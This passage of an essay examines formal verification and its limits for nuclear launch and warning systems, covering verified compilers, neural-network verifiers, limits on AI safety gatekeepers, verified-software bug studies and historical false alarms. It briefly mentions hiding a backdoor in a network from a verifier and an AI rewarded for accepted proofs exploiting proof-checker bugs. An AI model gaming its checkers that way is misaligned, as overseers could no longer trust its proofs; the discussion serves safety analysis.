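Guaranteeing a control system's behaviour would also require a correct compiler, the tool that translates source code into machine instructions. CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues at Inria, the French computer science institute, has a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves only as the source program allows. By 2009 the definitions and proofs came to about 42,000 lines and had taken about three person-years. The proof does not cover programs whose behaviour C leaves undefined, such as one that reads past the end of a list, and it assumes that the processor matches its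 description. CompCert also preserves the programmer's mistakes, so if the source code accepts a wrong launch code, the machine code will too.

### Proofs about neural networks

A learned component performs the same simple arithmetic whether it has learned well or badly, so engineers can't verify it by reading its instructions. Instead, they try to prove that its output stays within certain limits for every input in some range.

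For example, suppose a tiny network receives a number *x* between −1 and 1. One neuron calculates max(0, *x*), another calculates max(0, −*x*), and the output is their sum. A verifier has to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output is at most 1, so the sum is at most 2, but this bound is too loose to prove the limit. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is positive or zero, the second neuron gives 0 and the sum is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the first neuron gives 0 and the sum is again at most 1, so the limit holds in both cases. The best tools combine tighter bounds with this kind of splitting, but in the worst case each neuron doubles the number of cases.

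The best-known real example is a set of 45 neural networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons, five inputs and five possible recommendations. One specification is that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks and found counterexamples to others. Some of the original checks took days and some never finished. The latest annual competition for verification tools allowed under two minutes for each check (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

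The competition had 3,618 problems involving 553 networks, the largest with 138 million parameters. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

Most of the image problems involve modest properties, for example that the network gives the same answer when every pixel changes very slightly. Even this is hard to guarantee. One network, trained specially to make such proofs easier, classified 57.7 per cent of its test images correctly. The winning tool could prove for only 34.6 per cent of the test images that the answer was correct and would stay the same under changes of up to about 3 per cent of the brightness range.

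These proofs also start from images that people have already labelled. They don't show that a network will correctly classify an unfamiliar cloud, because nobody has a formula for deciding whether an image contains a missile. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, identifies this as a general weakness of formal verification, because properties that depend on meaning usually have no mathematical definition.

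The verification tools can be wrong too. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect answer or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, though only one for the winner. The organisers often don't know the right answer themselves, so they can reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Rounding also causes problems, because many tools assume exact arithmetic but computers round their results. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

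### Rice's theorem and a single safe design

In the early 1950s the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no computer program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program behaves in a given way, unless all programs do or none do.

No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it would ever launch a missile. Suppose one could. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, launches a missile if the checker reports that the program never will, and does nothing if the checker reports that it will. The checker would be wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always correct.

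Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it doesn't stop anyone from proving that a particular design is safe. The interlock is a program, and its proof took one paragraph. Similarly, no single method can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution, yet anyone can solve *x* + 2 = 5. The designers of a launch controller choose which program to write, so they can reject any design that they can't prove safe.

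Symons and Horner make a stronger claim, that nobody can completely verify any software that has to do arithmetic. They point out that the usual axioms of arithmetic describe infinitely many structures besides the ordinary numbers, and argue that a verifier would have to check the software against each one separately, which would take forever. This step is unconvincing, because a proof from the axioms holds in every structure that satisfies them, so one proof can settle infinitely many cases, as the argument for *n* crews does.

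### What the 2026 results rule out

Two papers from 2026 apply this kind of reasoning to AI. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must decide from the code whether each one may run. The argument has three main premises:

1. The AI can write any program that a computer could run, with no limit on time or memory.
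2. The rules concern only what a program visibly does, such as whether it ever performs a forbidden action.
3. The gatekeeper needs evidence for every decision, and a machine must be able to check that evidence in a finite time.

Therefore, no rulebook can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook fails to approve. The program searches for evidence that would get it approved under that rulebook, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the rulebook would have approved an unsafe program. A reliable rulebook contains no such evidence, so the search never ends and the program is safe, but the rulebook cannot approve it.

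Lamport distinguished safety rules, which require that something never happen, from liveness rules, which require that something eventually happen. A gatekeeper can confirm that a program breaks a safety rule by running it until it does, but has no general way to confirm that a program obeys one. For a liveness rule, such as a requirement to eventually answer every request, the gatekeeper has no general way to confirm either that a program obeys it or that it breaks it.

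The result depends on all three premises. The first fails if every program must stop within a time limit, because the gatekeeper can then run each one to the end. Pérez-Acle proves that, for some programs, an always-correct checker can't do much better than this. On a machine with *m* bits of memory, such a checker could need about 2^*m* steps. Without the second premise, the rule could be that a program's text must not contain a launch instruction, which is easy to check. Without the third, a rule can describe the safe programs exactly but gives no way of recognising them.

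Even when all three premises hold, a gatekeeper can be safe and useful. It needs a checkable list that includes every program that must run and excludes every dangerous one, but the list can omit other harmless programs. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, which adds small programs to an operating-system kernel only if it can prove them safe. A launch system loses almost nothing by rejecting other safe designs because it needs just one approved controller, though an AI agent that writes a new program for every task would lose more.

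The problem also seems to be rare unless someone is trying to defeat the checker. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps exposed every known violation.

The second paper, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026), is about single decisions instead of whole programs. Hasan represents each decision as a string of binary digits that contains the input, the AI's output and the policy the AI should follow. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a string of a million random binary digits almost certainly has a complexity of about a million.

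Hasan assumes that a substantial share of all possible strings represent decisions that comply with the policy, so some of these must be very complex. He also assumes that the verifier is a fixed logical system that proves only true statements, and that a computer can list all its proofs. Under these assumptions, there is some limit *n* such that the verifier can never prove that a particular string complies with the policy and has a complexity greater than *n*. If it could, a short program could search the proofs for the first such string and print it. That program would be a short description of the string, which contradicts the proof that its complexity is greater than *n*.

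Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant decision above a certain complexity. The theorem does not support this, because it is about proving compliance and complexity together, and the difficulty may lie entirely in proving complexity. Suppose the policy is that the output must always be "do not launch". The input could be a million random digits, but a verifier would only have to check the output to confirm that the decision complied. It could certify every compliant decision without proving how complex any of them was.

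Hasan's practical suggestion that each decision should come with its own proof is still useful. It would also work within Pérez-Acle's limits, since the system would refuse any action without a valid proof.

### AI with quantitative guarantees

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use of proof, called *guaranteed safe AI*. Developers would build a world model that describes how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, and write a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then produce a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or has at least a given probability of meeting it.

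For a missile-warning system, the world model would have to describe rockets, clouds, sensors and everything else that might look like an attack. As with the Minuteman figures, the risk from something the analysts left out could far exceed the limit they proved. A world model written before October 1960 could easily have left out the moon's effect on the Thule radar.

The objections in *Science of Safe AI* also apply to this proposal. Formal verification does not scale well to large AI systems, and "safety" means different things in different settings, so the specification is hard to write. One reply is to prove only what engineers can define. A committee including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark drafted *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities, for a conference of over 100 specialists. It discusses turning parts of what an AI has learned into ordinary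 code that engineers can verify, and compares this to a physicist who can write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognises their mother. In a launch system, engineers could probably verify the navigation this way, but not the recognition of missiles.

*The Singapore Consensus* describes formal verification as a 100 per cent guarantee under specified assumptions. It concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier models, the most capable AI systems, will behave. These methods can be applied to code that an AI has written, the software around the AI and the measures that contain it. Experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked formal verification ninth among priorities in AI security, with the similarly limited aim of blocking specific dangerous actions, such as sending out data without permission.

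### When AI writes the proof

The seL4 developers wrote that people are good at creating proofs and computers are very good at checking them. AI systems can now create machine-checked proofs too, which reduces the need for the most expensive kind of labour in a project like seL4. Engineers don't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because the proof assistant checks every step.

The 2026 competition gives some idea of the savings, though for a verification tool rather than a proof. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built a tool called vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It came second, settling 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. An older tool from the same university group settled 1,378, with 58 recorded errors, but it attempted about half as many sets of problems and ran without a graphics processor. A mistake in an AI-written verifier can make it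 report a proof that doesn't exist, whereas a proof assistant would reject a faulty AI-written proof.

AI helps less with checking whether the assumptions are true. Someone still has to check that the hardware matches its description and that the specification matches what people want. An AI could prove the interlock's original rule in seconds, but the reset would still leave crew A's old vote in place.

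## How a proved system can still cause a catastrophe

The launch interlock had a faulty reset despite a sound proof because the specification did not include everything the designers wanted. A proved system can also fail if its surroundings differ from what the engineers assumed, if unproved code around it has a fault, or if the proof tool gave a wrong result. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about how much these gaps matter, and testers have since looked for bugs in verified software.

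### A proof about a model

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, asked whether people could sleep more easily if someone proved that the programs of an automatic launch-on-warning system were correct. His answer was no, for the following reasons:

1. A computer acts on a model of the world. For example, some traffic lights treat a vehicle as a quantity of metal above a detector, so they often miss bicycles.
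2. Every model leaves things out, because the world has more detail than any description can hold.
3. Engineers write both the specification and the program in the terms of the model. The specification describes the result they want, and the program describes how to get it.
4. A proof of correctness shows that any system that obeys the program satisfies the specification. It compares two descriptions with each other.
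5. The machine acts in the real world, which includes everything the model leaves out.

The proof does not compare the model with the world, so it cannot show that the machine will do what people want. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

Even the specification can differ from what its writers meant. Smith imagines a program that must find two numbers whose product is a given number. For 14, it returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless. If the designers rule out 1, the program can return −1 and −14.

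This kind of mistake shows up as soon as someone looks at the output. A mistake in the model may not show up until the world does something unexpected. Suppose an automatic system launches missiles when satellites and radars both report an attack. Engineers could prove that

launch → satellite report ∧ radar report.

But people want a different guarantee:

launch → attack.

The second statement follows from the first only if one adds a third:

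satellite report ∧ radar report → attack.

The third statement is about rockets, clouds, the moon and anything else that might affect the sensors, so nobody can prove it by studying the program. In the earlier example with two independent sensors, a machine that fired when both reported an attack would launch by mistake about once every 2,700 years, even if its program were proved correct.

Smith saw no reason to think a proof would have revealed the problem behind the 1960 moonrise alarm. He added that one reason to doubt the alarm was that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, which a warning program's model would hardly have included. People usually come to trust a program after long use in its real setting, with some failures along the way, but a launch system cannot have such a trial. Smith did not think putting a person in charge would solve the problem if that person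 also had only seconds to decide, because people reason from incomplete models too. He suggested using treaties to slow weapons down.

In *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), the safety specialist Peter Ladkin replied that Smith's conclusion was far too general. A description can leave something out and still be exactly true, as when someone says that a jacket is red without mentioning its size. Ladkin also argued that people can compare a model with the world only if they know something about the world that does not come from the model. In some cases, they could write that knowledge directly into the specification.

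Ladkin also allows for broken hardware. Engineers can prove the statement "either the hardware has failed or the system meets condition P". If the system then does not meet P, they know to repair the hardware rather than the program.

Ladkin is right that some specifications match what people want. For example, a rule may say that a program must not send a firing signal before it receives a matching code. Engineers define these signals themselves, so Smith's argument weakens the rule little. But Ladkin agrees that requirements are the logical weak point, and he names missile warning as a case where nobody may be able to show that they match people's intentions. Smith's argument therefore succeeds against missile warning, the system that worried him most.

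### Can anyone prove what a physical machine will do?

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare wrote that once a program, its compiler and its hardware had all been proved correct, confidence in the program's results would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification was impossible in principle. *Can Programs Be Verified?*, by William Rapaport, lists 14 letters that Fetzer's article provoked.

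The logician Jon Barwise set out the dispute over program verification in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* in 1989. Fetzer accepted that people can prove things about an algorithm, an abstract procedure. But he argued that a running program is part of a physical system, whose behavior people can learn only from experience. He concluded that no proof can guarantee what a running program will do, and that trying to give such guarantees could do more harm than good.

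Barwise replied that the same gap exists wherever people apply mathematics to the world. Engineers cannot prove, in the strict sense, that a bridge will stand, but they can have very good evidence that their equations describe it. The evidence is unusually good for computers, because people design them to behave like the mathematical model. Ladkin pointed out in a 2019 message that Fetzer's claim fails even as a matter of logic, since any program meets a specification that is always true, though such a specification would be no use to an engineer.

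Paulson (2025) writes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that the argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether. But testing can miss failures that occur only under very specific conditions. A driver can judge an ordinary car from a short drive, but a program, in Paulson's comparison, is like a car that runs beautifully and might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

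These replies refute the claim that program proofs are pointless, but a proof still can't give an absolute guarantee, because a chip can fail. For a launch system, Barwise's distinction between a correct program and a correct computer system matters more. A correct system also requires an accurate model of the environment and the users, which is much harder to build than a model of a computer. Barwise noted that engineers normally correct such models after a failure, but they might not survive some failures to do so.

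### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) made a different objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other people read the proof, explain it in their own words and use the result. Even with that scrutiny, it took 11 years for anyone to find the flaw in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map. De Millo and colleagues argued that proofs about programs would get far less scrutiny because they are long and dull, and imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line proof that nobody would ever read. According to the computer science blog Computational Complexity (2021), their paper led to cuts in funding and discouraged students from entering the field.

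Computers have largely answered this objection, because they can check long, dull proofs without the lapses of a human reader. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) cites a 1979 comparison with the machine code that compilers produce, which nobody reads either, and notes that the four-colour theorem now has a machine-checked proof. Moshe Vardi, in a Communications of the ACM column, accepts that proofs need human scrutiny but thinks people can focus it on the small core of the proof assistant. The seL4 team used Isabelle, a proof assistant of this kind.

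No proof assistant can judge whether a specification describes what people want, so people still have to. The programmer W. D. Maurer replied to De Millo and colleagues that a proof of correctness has a formal step and an informal one, and that neither is valid without the other. The informal step is manageable for a launch interlock, because its rule fits on one line and many people can read it. It is much harder for a warning system with thousands of requirements.

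De Millo and colleagues warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe that a system cannot fail remove the safeguards that would limit the damage. Leslie Lamport, who replied to them in a 1979 letter, later complained that they had contrasted sensible engineers with only the most naive supporters of verification, but this warning applies to sensible engineers too. The designers of Euclid, a programming language for verified software, made no special provision for handling errors, because errors "should not occur in verified programs". Officials could make the same mistake with a launch system if they treated a proof about its computer as a reason to remove a separate lock that also protected against stray current, a faulty chip or a wrong specification.

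### Requirements and the loss of Ariane 5

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-program experiment with John Knight, has worked on software safety for about 40 years. In a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM, she argues that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. She has seen hundreds of such accidents, and none involved a programmer's error in implementing requirements that were correct, complete and safe. She concludes that formal verification would not have prevented any of them.

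The Ariane 5 rocket first flew on 4 June 1996, with a navigation unit reused from Ariane 4. One of the unit's calculations converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 37 seconds after ignition the number exceeded that limit.

The official inquiry found that the unit then followed its specification, which required its processor to shut down after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason. The main unit sent diagnostic data, which the flight computer treated as real measurements. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a nonexistent error in the flight path, and the rocket broke up. The calculation that caused the shutdown had no purpose after lift-off.

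Engineers could have proved that Ariane 5's navigation unit met its written specification, because the specification required the shutdown and did not include the rocket's flight path. This supports Leveson's argument. But they could also have tried to prove that the conversion would never produce an error. That proof would have required an upper limit on horizontal speed, which someone could have compared with the planned flight. The engineers protected four of the seven conversions at risk but left three unprotected to save processor time, because they thought those numbers could not get too large.

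Leveson's claim is also hard to refute, because almost any programming error can count as a missing requirement. The Therac-25 radiation machine killed patients in the 1980s partly because of programming flaws. The earlier Therac-20 had some of the same flaws, but its hardware prevented them from doing harm. One could blame the deaths on the code or on the lack of a requirement for such hardware. Leveson gives no count of accidents by cause, either.

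Even so, her main point is well supported. Hoare came close to making the same point in 1995, when he wrote that the world did not suffer much from the problems that verification research was meant to solve. As far as anyone has shown, none of the four false alarms that earlier sections traced to the moon, sunlight, a research rocket and simulated data came from a program that violated its specification.

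### Random tests of C compilers

There is better evidence on how often verified software itself fails. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined and lets compilers choose in another 52, so Csmith generates only programs with a single correct result. The researchers translated each program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the results. If two results differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

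"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs found over three years. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Even CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof, had bugs, but they were in parts that the proof did not cover.

By then, CompCert's developers had proved its middle section, which rearranges programs to make them faster. Yang and colleagues found no bugs there, although they found bugs in that section of all the other compilers. By early 2011, a development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find a mistranslation, after about six years of processor time. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes this result on the blog of Richard Lipton, one of the three critics from 1979.

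Csmith could not find bugs in how compilers handle text strings, decimal fractions or functions that call themselves, because the programs it generated had none of these. It also could not find a mistake that all the compilers made in the same way. But the comparison is still convincing, because the difference between the proved code and similar unproved code is so large.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

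Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that let several computers keep copies of the same data even when some crash. All three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, had machine-checked proofs. The team read the code, tested it with disrupted networks and files, and checked whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others.

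The study found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and disk. Three were in the verification tools and two were in the specifications. In more than eight months, the study found no bugs in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate their copies, although known bugs in comparable unverified systems included many protocol errors.

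Some of the shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the network. Verdi's programmers assumed a server would receive a client's whole request at once, so a request that arrived in two pieces could crash it. Chapar's programmers assumed the network would never lose or duplicate a message, but they used a communication method that allows both. If an old update arrived a second time, the server could apply it again and overwrite newer data. The same bug in a launch network could let a duplicate of an old "enable" message cancel a later "disable".

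One specification bug was that IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so a duplicated message could make it repeat a request. Two of the three tool bugs were more alarming, because they could lead IronFleet's verification tool to accept incorrect programs. The third only prevented verification.

Fonseca and colleagues warn against generalising from three research prototypes and 16 bugs. They focused on the code and specifications, so they may have missed problems in the operating systems or proof tools.

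A proof can also cover only the design, which programmers then implement by hand. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* (2026) describes bugs in programs based on Raft, a protocol with a formal specification. The programmers had not proved their code correct, as Verdi's developers had for their own implementation of Raft, so it was not guaranteed to match the design.

### When the proof tool is wrong

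Rounding can invalidate a neural-network verifier's proof. On an ordinary computer, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0 instead of 1, because the computer has too few digits to store the extra 1. If a network's decision depends on that result, a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic can prove a property that the running network does not have.

In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of MIT found slightly altered images that changed a neural network's answer, although a verifier had certified that no such images existed. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues showed that someone could use very large and very small numbers to hide a back door in a network from a well-known verifier. Most of the verification tools in the 2026 competition still made errors.

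Proof assistants are more reliable, but they have also had bugs. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that developers had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, the proof assistant behind CompCert. Few people would trigger such a bug by accident, but an AI system rewarded for every proof the checker accepts might be more likely to find one, because a false proof would earn the same reward as a real one. A second checker, written separately, would reduce this risk.

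### Which failures are common

The table sorts the cases into four kinds. Three of the 11 shim-layer bugs appear under false assumptions because they came from mistaken beliefs about how the network delivers messages. Others might also belong there.

| Kind of failure | Bugs found by Fonseca and colleagues | Other examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | 2 | The interlock's faulty reset |
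| False assumption about the surroundings | 3 | Ariane 5's flight path |
| Unverified surrounding code | 8 | Mistranslations by unproved parts of CompCert |
| Faulty proof tool | 3 | Rounding errors in neural-network verifiers |

The most common faults in verified software were in the surrounding code, while wrong requirements and false assumptions were the main causes of the accidents Leveson describes. Testers find every bug they can, including many that only crash a server, whereas accident investigators see only the failures that got past testing and did harm. Ordinary tests can catch crashes, but they will probably miss a wrong requirement if the testers believe it too. A thoroughly tested launch system would therefore be more likely to fail because of a wrong requirement or false assumption than because of a fault in the surrounding code.

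A proof can also rest on false assumptions about the processor. Vardi cites Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that exploit the difference between the official description of a chip's instructions and what happens inside the chip. A proof based on that description would not rule out either attack.

Faulty tools seem to rarely cause failures when a small, well-studied program checks the proof. They cause failures much more often in neural-network verification. Failures in the proved code itself are the rarest, and neither Yang and colleagues nor Fonseca and colleagues found one.

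### The case for proof

Defenders of verification can accept nearly all of these criticisms. A proof rules out whole classes of fault, including faults too rare for testers to find. Trying to write a proof also helps, because engineers have to state exactly what they mean, and Smith acknowledged that they often find bugs this way.

Engineers can also use a proof to decide where to look for the remaining faults. Fonseca and colleagues found all 16 bugs in the specifications, shim layers and supporting tools, which were typically only a few hundred lines of code. They built a testing kit for these parts that could detect 13 of the bugs automatically. According to Paulson, the seL4 developers still test the parts that their proof assumes are correct, as well as the kernel's speed and whether its functions do what users expect.

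Smith's objection also applies to testing and simulation. A simulated attack is based on the same kind of model as the specification, so it will leave out the moon if the designers did not think of it. Leveson makes the same criticism of simulators for self-driving cars.

The value of listing the assumptions can be put mathematically. Suppose engineers have proved that a system never takes a forbidden action as long as assumptions A₁ to Aₙ all hold. The system can then take that action only if at least one assumption is false, so

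P(forbidden action) ≤ P(A₁ false) + P(A₂ false) + … + P(Aₙ false).

If a proof rests on five assumptions, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of being false, the risk of the forbidden action is at most one in 2,000. Unlike the calculations for redundant channels, this one does not require the failures to be independent. The list of assumptions must include the correctness of the proof tool and, if the forbidden action is "launching without an attack", that the sensors never report an attack that is not happening.

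For a code-checking lock, engineers could examine each assumption separately and perhaps make each one very unlikely to fail. For automatic launch on warning, the assumption about the sensors would account for most of the total probability of failure. Writing that assumption down would let a reviewer ask what else could produce the same readings. Such a review might have identified the moon as a possible source before 1960, when a US early-warning radar mistook its echoes for a missile attack.

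## Withholding the power to act from the machine

A proof about a launch program depends on assumptions about its sensors, processor and requirements. If the machine lacks a part it needs to act, those assumptions don't matter, because nothing the program does can cause the catastrophic action. Early American nuclear weapons had this protection, but the armed forces gave it up, largely because it made the weapons slow to use.

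### Bombs without their cores

In many early American bombs, the ball of high explosive had an opening for a capsule of nuclear material. Crews kept the capsule in a separate container and usually inserted it into the bomb during the flight to the target. Plummer and Greenwood call this "the ultimate in nuclear detonation safety", because the weapon did not exist until someone assembled it.

Without the capsule, no fire, short circuit or saboteur could cause a nuclear explosion. The high explosive could still go off, and Wolfgang notes that it did in several accidents. The protection also ended once the crew inserted the capsule.

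At first the separate capsule added little to the preparation time, because charging the bombs' batteries took longer than any other step. A charged battery lasted less than a month. In the mid-1950s Sandia's engineers introduced thermal batteries, which stay inert until an electrical pulse heats them and then supply power at once. A weapon with these batteries became known as a "wooden bomb", because it needed hardly more care than a piece of wood. Inserting the capsule now accounted for more of the delay.

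Plummer and Greenwood explain that fear of a surprise attack made last-minute assembly impractical. Missiles ruled it out, since nobody can insert a capsule into a warhead in flight, and doing it before launch would have taken time that planners did not expect to have. Wolfgang adds that last-minute assembly also exposed workers to more radiation, made the nuclear material hard to track, and risked mistakes by crews inserting capsules in mid-air.

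Weaver points out that sealed weapons were therefore safer for the people who handled them. But protection against a nuclear explosion now depended on switches instead of physical separation. This added a way to fail, just as joining two unconnected pipes with a closed valve makes a leak possible. The motor-driven switches used for this purpose operated inadvertently more than 30 times.

The Navy kept its weapons incomplete for longer. It insisted on a removable part that the local commander held until the decision to fire, according to William Stevens's history of weapon safety, which the National Security Archive published. The Archive suggests that this part may have been a plug-in detonator. If so, a stray current or a disloyal sailor could not have fired the weapon without it, but the commander, who held it, still could have fired the weapon. Stevens wrote that the loss of readiness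 was "intolerable" for ballistic missiles on submarines, where a crew would presumably have had to fit the part to every warhead before firing.

Handling a removable part can also cause an accident. Early Army warheads had a green plug that kept the circuits safe and a red one that armed them. During a training exercise in the early 1950s, a technician saw a reading that suggested battery power had arrived too soon, and pulled out the red plug to make the warhead safe. This sent current to the detonators through an unintended path that nobody had noticed. The training warhead contained no explosive, but a real one would have killed the crew.

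### Taking missiles off alert

Engineers can also disconnect a missile from its launch controls without taking the warhead apart. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Safing US Nuclear Missiles* (2015) recommends using a switch that isolates each land-based missile from outside launch signals. A faulty computer or a forged order then cannot launch the missile until someone goes to the silo and turns the switch back. Other methods, such as removing the warheads or immobilising the silo doors, take longer to reverse.

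The switch does not protect against a fault in the missile itself, so it is a weaker guarantee than removing the core. But it helps against false warnings, which codes and strong links cannot do. The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1995 all ended within about half an hour. If reconnecting the missiles takes several hours, a president who believes such an alarm cannot launch them before it ends.

Both superpowers have taken missiles off alert before. *Reykjavik Revisited*, a collection of studies on nuclear disarmament, cites the precedent of 1991, when President George H. W. Bush stood down the American bomber force and 450 Minuteman II missiles, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, took similar steps.

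The main objection is that taking missiles off alert could make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose two hostile countries have both disconnected their missiles, and one begins to reconnect them. The other has to do the same, and whichever finishes first could attack while the other's missiles are still unusable. The Obama administration gave this reason for keeping American missiles on alert in its 2010 nuclear review, according to NTI, a nuclear-security organisation. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear "De-Alerting" and Effective Decision Time* describes a second objection, from critics who dislike launching on warning but want to keep the option as a deterrent.

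*Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), works through a hypothetical race between a red side and a blue side. In answer to the first objection, it argues that existing forces would also raise their readiness in a crisis, and that a race that takes three months is much better than one that takes three hours (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *New Report*).

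Who is right depends mainly on whether some weapons would survive an attack. The United States has submarines at sea that an enemy cannot easily find, so an opponent who finished reconnecting first would still face retaliation. A country that keeps all its missiles in known places has more to fear from such an opponent. Disconnecting only the land-based missiles would still allow a mistaken launch from submarines, although a president would have less reason to hurry. Leaders might also reconnect everything in a crisis, when they would be most likely to believe a false warning.

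### A human decision as a barrier

Governments more often withhold the power to act by requiring a person to decide. This is a weaker barrier than a missing core, because a false report from a computer can still lead a person to order a launch.

A person can contribute knowledge that the machine lacks. Petrov's belief that nobody would start a war with five missiles, for example, is not something a satellite can measure. People also take time to decide, and a false reading may disappear meanwhile.

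A person provides these advantages only if they are prepared to reject the machine's report, have enough time to do so, and have some information that did not come from the machine. In 2003 the crew of an American air-defence battery had little time and almost no information from any other source.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies the objects its radar detects. It can fire automatically or wait for an operator's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

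On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot battery's computer classified it as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery sent a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The battery's crew fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The computer's rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower, to match what Iraq had. A power failure had probably disabled the device on the Tornado that should have replied. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew contacted headquarters through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of nearby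 aircraft. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had concentrated on general threats, not on Iraq's weapons or on how to spot a false alarm.

The crew's approval added little protection, because almost everything they knew came from the system that had made the mistake. The missing reply, which looked like separate evidence, could not distinguish an enemy missile from a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, because neither would reply. The board also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting might therefore have saved the aircraft even if nobody had doubted the computer, but it could have killed the crew if the object had been a missile.

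On 2 April a Patriot unit destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). After the first shootdown, crews had to keep their launchers on standby. When the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an officer ordered the launchers made ready in preparation. But the battery was set to fire automatically, so making the launchers ready released the missiles, though nobody had given an order to fire.

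In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly and that batteries had too little information about what was happening around them. It also found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army trained operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

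These figures show why trusting the software was dangerous. Suppose it had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would have raised about four false alarms, and 69 per cent of its alarms would have been real. Operators who always believed the software would have been right most of the time, but would still have shot down about four friendly aircraft.

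### Perimeter and the case for automation

People who defer to machines and have only a minute to decide may not add enough safety to justify the delay. Supporters of automated retaliation also worry that an attack could kill the people who have to decide. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to deal with this danger. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains that Perimeter would check for signs of a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, pass launch authority to a lower-ranking officer.

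The fullest public account of how automatic it was is David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which relies partly on Valery Yarynich, a former officer in the Soviet missile forces. Designers considered a fully automatic version, but the Soviet Union did not deploy it. The one that entered service in 1985 left the last step to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could send up rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. On this account, the rule was

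launch order → system activated ∧ nuclear explosions detected ∧ no contact with leaders ∧ officers act.

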